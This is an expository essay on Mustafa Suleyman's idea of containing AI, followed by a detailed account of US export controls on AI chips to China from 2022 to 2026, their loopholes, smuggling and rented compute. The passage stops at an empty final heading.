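# Chokepoints, audits, treaties and criticism by practitioners as ways to control powerful technologies

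## The containment problem and four tools proposed for it

In technology policy, containment means the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary stop a technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepMind in London in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, gave the word this sense. He developed the idea with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar in *The Coming Wave* (2023). They ask whether and how societies can keep control of AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones). Suleyman narrates the book in the first person, so people usually attribute its arguments to him alone.

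Control in this sense comes in degrees. The book's third chapter, extracted in Rowe (2025), *From the Page*, applies the idea to every stage of a technology's life, from keeping it from spreading at all to closing it down after release. The word "containment" comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan proposed to keep the Soviet Union behind its borders, but Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, rejects most of the parallel. He would put only things like rogue malware or an engineered pathogen in a sealed box. He wants AI to stay in use and society to stay "capable, at the limit, of saying no". On that reading, a licence requirement or a delay of a few years counts as containment.

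More recently he has also used the word in a narrower sense. *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports on a January 2026 post in which he distinguishes containment, which means limiting what an individual AI system can do, from alignment, which means giving the system good values. Supply chains, audits and treaties belong to the older, broader meaning.

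### Why containment looks impossible

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and most of the book defends that claim. Suleyman starts with price, arguing that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. Each fall in price gives regulators more people to watch. His 2024 essay gives figures for two examples. Europe had one printing press of Gutenberg's kind in the 1440s and around 1,000 some fifty years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in the eight years after he built his first practical one in 1885, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines.

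Competition is another obstacle to containment. States compete for military and economic advantage, companies compete for very large profits, and researchers gain status by publishing what they find. Suleyman has faced this problem himself. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked him why he was urging the world to buy time while his company at the time, Inflection AI, was planning a training run 10 or 100 times larger than the one behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Suleyman answered that he did not think a run of that size was dangerous in itself, that taking part let him influence the rules, and that the models would arrive with or without him. The last point may well be true, but every other developer can say the same, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

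The last difficulty is generality, which the book calls "omni-use". A government loses little by banning a product that does one harmful thing. AI and synthetic biology could also lead to new medicines and clean energy, so a control strict enough to stop the worst uses will probably stop some good ones too, and the people who lose them will object. Suleyman adds that both technologies improve unusually fast, let small groups do damage on a large scale, and increasingly run without a human operator.

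The law of spread is partly true by selection. Technologies are called "foundational" largely because they have spread, so a list of them, from the plough to the telephone, could hardly show anything else. In *AI's Wave*, their review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) also expect professional historians of technology to find the wave metaphor simplistic. The weaker claim that cheap and useful things with many willing makers are hard to hold back still stands, and it is reason enough to worry.

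Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample and a weak point in the argument. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman grants that only one country has ever used them in war, in 1945, and that arsenals are far below their 1980s peak. He still calls them a "very partial and uneasy exception", because thousands of warheads remain deployed, new states keep trying to build them, and there have been many accidents and near misses. By that standard, almost nothing counts as contained. The book's glossary defines containment much more loosely, as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down" a technology, and by that definition the nuclear record looks like a partial success. Some of the gap between the claims that containment is "not possible" and that it "must be possible" comes from switching between these two standards.

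### Catastrophe on one side, surveillance on the other

The case for "must" begins with what could happen without control. Suleyman describes a seminar, held shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, at which a professor explained that DNA synthesisers now fit on a garage bench and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. The professor added that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". This is a very strong claim from one unnamed expert, and Suleyman's argument doesn't require anything so strong. He accepts that each catastrophe of this kind may be unlikely, but holds that even a slim chance of losses on such a scale calls for urgent attention.

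The obvious response for a government that takes the danger seriously is to watch everyone who might cause it. But if the tools keep getting cheaper, that group will grow to include nearly everyone. Suleyman expects some states to respond this way and end up with constant surveillance of their whole population, justified as a way to prevent disaster. He doesn't think outright bans are a solution either. He doubts that states or companies would give up such valuable technologies, and he thinks societies that stop developing new ones tend to become unstable and collapse.

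The dilemma, in his terms, is that openness may lead to catastrophe and the effort to prevent it may lead to techno-authoritarian dystopia. He sees a "narrow path" between the two, which he thinks gets narrower as the technology gets cheaper. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called the spread of power to many people the primary threat to the nation-state, then called the misuse of centralised power "equally bad".

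Suleyman ends the first chapter with the words "for all our sakes, containment must be possible". This states a need without giving any reason to think it will be met, and he says openly that nobody yet has a plan that would meet it. Evidence about whether containment is feasible has to come from cases where people have tried it.

### Ten steps, and four with a record

The book's fourteenth chapter offers ten steps: fund far more research on technical safety, audit the technology, use chokepoints to slow it down, bring critics into the work of building it, give companies purposes besides profit, equip governments to build and regulate technology themselves, conclude treaties, create a culture in which engineers admit failures, build a popular movement, and make all of these work together. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, judged most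 if not all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and the cost. But he did not assess them individually, and they are very unequal. Four of them (chokepoints, audits, treaties and criticism by practitioners) already have a record, some of it decades long and much of it outside AI.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that whoever governs them can deny the product to others. The owner of an island's only petrol station, for example, can refuse fuel to drivers until a second station opens. Suleyman claims only that chokepoints can slow the wave "for some period of time and in some areas", which would give regulators and the builders of defences more time.

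A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor operates what it examines. House buyers hire surveyors because they can't rely on the seller's word about the roof. This problem is severe for safety claims about AI, since the developer usually knows far more than anyone outside. When asked in 2023 which voluntary commitments should become law, Suleyman put "scale audits" first, meaning checks on how large a company's latest model is. Later, at Microsoft, he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination between the leading laboratories would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. TecnoAndroid, in *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, reports that the company's new code of conduct for AI provides for independent checks and for thresholds tied to the computing power used in training.

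Treaties bind rivals who each want the other to hold back. Both can be better off if they accept limits, but each will comply only while it can check that the other is complying too. Arms-control specialists call this checking verification. Suleyman wants "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty", an agreement that sets limits across borders.

Practitioner-led criticism is the norm that those who build a technology should be the first to look for its dangers, report them and act on them. An electrician follows this norm when he calls last year's customer to say that the wiring he installed is unsafe, even though the admission is against his own interest. Suleyman starts with the critics instead. He writes that "credible critics must become practitioners", meaning that people who write about technology should also build it. Both ideas call for people who have a working knowledge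 of a technology and are willing to find fault with it. Suleyman also addresses the builders, writing that technologists, more than anyone else, must face the consequences of their work.

An employer may not welcome a practitioner who criticizes its technology. In *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, the Center for Genetics and Society objects that the book has no place for Timnit Gebru. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were already practitioners when Google, by the Center's account, removed them from their roles after they complained that the company's technology could reproduce social biases.

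Because of the dilemma, each of these tools has drawbacks. A state that holds a chokepoint has to track where the goods go after the sale, and it gains power over everyone who needs them. Auditors need access to private systems and records, and a serious treaty may put inspectors on foreign soil. Criticism from inside requires the least surveillance, but it relies on the conscience of people whose salaries depend on the product. Suleyman acknowledges such drawbacks in a passage from the book quoted on the P2P Foundation's page on technological containment. He writes that limiting the spread of technology means "real censorship", possibly beyond national borders, that others may see it, perhaps rightly, as American hegemony, and that he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

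### Who would do the containing?

Someone has to carry all of this out. Mitcham and Fuchs observe that the book repeatedly states what "we" must do, but that "we" sometimes means the two authors, sometimes AI researchers and entrepreneurs, and sometimes scientists and engineers in general, the West, or all of humanity. Humanity has no body through which it could make decisions about AI, and the smaller groups often want different things.

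Suleyman saw this gap himself. In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, he responds to the common argument that because we build technology, we can fix the problems it creates. He replies that "there is no functional 'we' here". He calls the grand "we" meaningless at present and proposes to build one, which is roughly the job of the popular movement in his ninth step. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that the European Union or the United States could serve as the model for a global order, and they ask whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. They also reject his comparison of safety research to the Apollo programme. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon, which was a daunting problem, and raising people out of poverty, which is a different kind of problem, and they place international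 AI safety in the second category.

Gardels argues in *Containing AI In Open Societies* that the gap is likely to widen, because technologies that give power to many people also weaken the legitimacy of the state and any other authority that might restrain them. This makes a common response harder to organize as it becomes more necessary.

The objection seems right about the programme as a whole, but it applies unequally to the four tools because they need a "we" of very different sizes. One government with legal authority over a handful of firms can operate a chokepoint. An audit needs a regulator, a court or a large customer who will act on a bad result, and criticism by practitioners needs a profession or an employer that does not punish it. Only treaties require agreement among rivals, and even then a few states may be enough if they are the ones with the technology. A smaller "we" is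 easier to assemble, but it leaves more people under a control in which they had no say.

### Four questions to put to any control

Suleyman's reasons for pessimism suggest how to test a control in practice.

- Can anyone see the activity? A factory chimney is visible from the road, while a copied file on a laptop is not. Falling prices usually make this harder, since small and cheap equipment is easier to hide.
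- Can anyone stop it? Seeing a violation does not end it. A resident may hear illegal building work next door at midnight and have nobody to call. With a general-purpose technology the authority must also be able to stop the harmful use without shutting down the rest.
- Who gains by defecting, that is, by breaking the rule while others keep it? If the gain is large and the penalty small, a control rests on goodwill. The defector need not be a villain: he may simply believe, as Suleyman did about Inflection's models, that someone else will go ahead anyway.
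- How long does the control last? Substitutes appear, skills spread and political will fades. The summary of the ten steps that accompanies the 80,000 Hours interview warns against relying too much on delay and gives the aim as a new and somewhat stable equilibrium. A chokepoint that holds for four years is worth having if somebody spends those years building a defence, and worth much less if nobody does.

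## How the United States controls China's access to AI chips

Since October 2022, US law has required a government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues the rules. It has revised them about once a year, mostly to close gaps that chip sellers and Chinese buyers had found. Since 2025 it has also loosened some of them.

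### What a chokepoint needs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, sets out a general theory of how economic networks give some states power over others. A bank that wants to send money abroad joins the payment system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Over decades this produces a few central nodes on which almost everyone depends. A state with legal authority over such a node can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. US officials searched its records for terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure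 from the United States and the European Union.

Chip-making became concentrated for a different reason. Each new generation of chips costs more and takes more accumulated skill, so most competitors dropped out. The resulting dependence is similar, though. A government can exploit it only if the product has few suppliers and no near substitute, a new supplier would take a long time to appear, and the government has authority over the existing ones. Using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to develop alternatives, so these conditions may not last.

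### Who holds each step of the supply chain

The narrowest chokepoint is lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML spent almost two decades developing them, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship any to China.

Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, including those of Nvidia and AMD, and its only close competitors are Samsung and Intel. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

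Nvidia and AMD, both based in California, design AI chips but own no factories. Google and Amazon also design chips, mainly for their own data centres, and Huawei designs them in China. Nvidia's hold on the market comes partly from CUDA, the software most developers use to program its chips. Tom's Hardware reports in *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* that a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud told Reuters that training leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia's products.

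Data centres are the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the largest, but anyone with enough money, land and electricity can fill a building with chips and rent out time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced US AI chips in the early 2020s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

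Several crucial suppliers are foreign companies, over which the United States would normally have no authority. But under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over an item made entirely abroad if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if a factory made it on US-designed equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some US equipment, so the rule covers TSMC and the Korean memory makers. It works best when allied governments cooperate. In November 2026 the US Senate was considering bills to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

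### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute (processing power). Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of the three for governments to control. Large amounts of it are detectable, because thousands of chips in one place need a big building and megawatts of electricity. Compute is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas nobody can take back a dataset or an algorithm once it has leaked. It is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run. Sastry and colleagues also cite the concentration of the supply chain.

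They also warn that badly designed controls on compute could harm privacy and concentrate power. Excludability is weaker than it looks, because a company in Shanghai can use a chip without possessing it. The company can send its data over the internet to a machine in Malaysia and get back a trained model.

### How the rules measure a chip

US rules score a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

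TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion single operations. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

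The score multiplies speed by bit length because a chip can work faster on less precise numbers. The H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is about the same for both. A manufacturer therefore can't make a chip look slower or faster by quoting a different precision.

For a group of chips, BIS adds up the scores and calls the sum aggregate TPP. The rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million for a data centre's services to Chinese customers. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s, both newer Nvidia chips, are enough.

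TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, not how quickly it can fetch data from its memory or exchange data with other chips. Both speeds matter a great deal in practice, and leaving them out created two of the gaps in the rules.

### From October 2022 to December 2024

Before October 2022, US chip controls relied heavily on lists of forbidden buyers, such as companies with ties to the Chinese military. A civilian company could buy a chip and pass it to a listed one. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022 covered China as a whole. According to JD Supra, it targeted the sourcing, production and development of Chinese semiconductors, so it restricted chip-making equipment as well as finished chips.

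The rule required a licence for an AI chip if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a legal alternative, the A800, which matched the A100's score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar change to the H100 to produce the H800, which was also legal.

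BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of transfer speed. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the new thresholds. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many smaller chips, BIS also introduced a test of performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the strictest control if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

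If Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters, each quarter would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would still have needed a licence because of its performance density. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19.4, and a quarter of the performance on a quarter of the area gives the same density.

Two other changes covered sales through third countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a worldwide licence requirement for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS also extended the licence requirement to about forty countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab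 Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would presume approval for most buyers in countries without an embargo and denial for China.

Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, fell just below the thresholds for the lighter control. That control covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, or a density of at least 3.2, and the H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Nvidia limited the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it fast memory, which the H20 can read at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than an H100. This helps most with running a trained model, when a processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

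In December 2024, BIS extended its controls on AI hardware to high-bandwidth memory through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Its earlier controls had concentrated on processors, so a Chinese company that designed its own processor could still buy foreign memory to go with it. The new control applied only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which came with its memory attached. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to stop Chinese factories from replacing American chip-making tools with foreign ones. According to Mondaq's account, BIS presumed that every foreign tool contained an American chip, and a single chip was enough for it to claim authority over sales to China or, for some tools, to particular Chinese factories.

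### The Diffusion Rule and the reversals of 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week. One, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese designer could order chips through a front company, and the foundry might not know who would use them. The rule required foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip unless they had grounds, specified in the rule, to think otherwise.

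The other, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, proposed a licence requirement for the whole world, with exemptions for close allies and limits for most other countries. Restrictions had covered only China and some forty other countries, so buyers elsewhere could resell the chips or build data centres for Chinese customers. Under the framework, a customer could receive 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. BIS also put a control on the unpublished weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models, since a company that obtained them would not need the chips to train its own model. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gave a commercial aim, which was to have the world's AI run "on American rails".

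Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, BIS (2025) announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US allies. The rule addressed a real gap, but it made dozens of friendly governments ask for permission to restrain one rival. It remained on the books for eighteen months after the announcement, but BIS never enforced it and put no comparable rule in its place.

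The Trump administration reversed its policy on the H20 within months, although the chip itself had not changed. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The order also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

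The H200 was a much larger concession. It has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832, while the B200, at 36,000, does not. According to Tom's Hardware, the announcement came with the conditions that each chip pass through the United States for inspection on its way from Taiwan and that the government collect a 25% duty there.

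According to the same report, officials had come to believe that strict denial was speeding up Chinese work on domestic chips, and that selling chips one generation behind the best might slow that work while preserving an American lead. The argument is reasonable, but it changes the purpose of the control. The 2023 rule was meant to keep any data-centre chip with a total processing performance above 4,800 out of China. The H200 has more than three times that limit, and Tom's Hardware puts its performance at roughly six times that of the H20. The control now only delayed China's access by about one generation, and the president could adjust the delay.

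### The rule of November 2026 on rented chips

None of these rules clearly covered renting, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a B200 could apparently pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on one. On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Its central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that the supplier knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing more than that amount to such companies had 90 days to obtain a licence.

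Data centres that operate as one pooled system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips over several buildings. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not see the same security threat in them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 does the relevant arithmetic as fast as the H100, so this cluster had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, and a foreign data centre would now need a licence to provide it. But the threshold limits only how much computing power a centre provides at one time, not for how long. With 757 H100s, just inside the threshold, the same training would take about five months instead of two. A model that needed a hundred times as much arithmetic would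 take over forty years. The rule therefore still allows models like V3 to be trained, but it should seriously obstruct the training of much larger ones, provided that BIS can find out who is renting.

BIS gives that job to the sellers. A company that exports chips must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence. The rule also brings back Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, because the United States now requires foreign companies to gather information about all their customers in order to deny computing power to some.

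The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because BIS considers the risk that chips will be shipped on from there to China higher than normal. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the chips and the parties. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exports to about 45 countries need a licence, up from about 40. It adds that most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need one, but that BIS will presume approval, and that buyers on an approved list need none.

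Another part of the rule tightens the foundry rule of January 2025 by giving foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is exempt if its designer comes from a country subject to the licence requirement. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having them made abroad.

Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the country tiers and the control on model weights, among other provisions (National Law Review, 2026). BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, on which its authority over foreign manufacturers depends. The new rule still does part of what the Diffusion Rule did, using a shorter list of countries and a test based on who uses the chips.

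According to the National Law Review's commentary, the new data-centre provision covers only chips that have left the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia or Texas without triggering it.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS argues in the rule that some renting was already illegal. Since 2023 companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now reads those words to include any case in which such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies in violation to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity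 as a service fell outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

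## What the chip controls have achieved

The controls have kept China far behind the United States in computing power, but much less so in AI models. Whether they have delayed China by months or years depends on whether one measures computing power or models, and on how many chips Chinese companies obtained despite them.

### China's share of the world's AI chips

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. On this measure, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the Chinese share had fallen over time.

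The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, which might add another three percentage points, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs records and domestic production figures that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, including rented and smuggled chips, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian site ServerNews. Nvidia will probably ship about five times as much computing power this year alone.

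### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

China's main hope of replacing Nvidia is Huawei. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates how the two companies compare this year:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers, in trillion operations a second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
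| Memory speed of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 (950DT version) | 8 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million (Rubin) |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

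The effect of the controls is easiest to trace at Huawei, which is short of what they restrict. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the Dutch machines that print the finest patterns, so it fits half as many transistors into the same area. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory instead, and many others depend on smuggled memory or on Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls blocked such purchases. Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects the foreign stocks to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

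Those are forecasts, and Huawei has ways to partly make up for the shortage. It sells a system that links 384 chips into one unit, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72, and it says its next training chip will arrive three quarters early. But larger systems need more of the chips that are in short supply. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

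### Why the lag in models is hard to interpret

Chinese models trail the best closed models by months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks and found that they did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Institute for Progress puts the general lag at about six and a half months.

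Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy the chips. Chinese companies would probably trail somewhat even without the controls, since they have less money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure this year, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

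The lag could also understate the controls' effect. Chinese developers can narrow it through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would normally give a lead of 13 months, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. The 13-month figure comes from a statistical model, and China rejects the accusation that its developers distil American models maliciously. Measuring from release dates can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because an American company may test a model privately for months before releasing it.

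Chinese developers have also become good at saving compute. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan describes a DeepSeek design that reduces the compute needed to process long texts and that other Chinese laboratories have copied. He gives a similar example from Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the shortage is now "a managed condition rather than a crisis", although the laboratories still want more advanced chips.

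Supporters of the controls have another explanation. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that a shortage of chips affects a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with few chips can still gather enough for one excellent model, but it will run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. This is plausible, but it makes the case for the controls hard to refute, because supporters could count a large lag as success without counting a small one as failure.

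More direct evidence comes from what Chinese companies do when they lack American chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed training of its next model, and that DeepSeek's models still ran mostly on Western hardware. DeepSeek later said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips. But as Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, "training" covers several stages, and Huawei didn't specify whether its chips were used for the expensive first one. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their latest models. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell them in China, so if DePue is right, the companies rented them or bought them from smugglers.

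### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected cases. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell in a year. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates rely partly on the same few cases, and the share of smuggling that is detected is close to a guess. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, with a range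 of 10% to 80%.

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth arrived, all within two months of 2025. Similar amounts may have reached China by other routes, judging by trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

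Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to track chips after they are sold. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. It is unclear whether the missing 50,000 are in China. US authorities have since confirmed a criminal investigation, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been criticized because his department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that lawmakers are also asking whether Nvidia intervened in a smuggling investigation. Nvidia holds much of the information about where its chips are, and it profits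 from selling more of them.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could get the same computing power more easily by renting it. The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access would supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's model puts the share at a fifth in November 2026, or at a third (about 1.2 million H100-equivalents) if only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models are counted.

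Renting should be easier to police than smuggling, because there are few data centres and they don't move. According to ChinaTalk's count, three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Official pressure seems to have had some effect before BIS issued its rule on renting. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

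ChinaTalk expects the rule to give the United States about six more months of lead in computing power, if the Commerce Department enforces it. Roughly, every 10% of rented compute that the rule actually cuts off would delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The exemption for recommendation systems could reduce this effect. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs enormous recommendation systems, and BIS would have to check that exempted chips are used for nothing else. Chinese companies may also move to data centres inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage this.

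### Licensed chips

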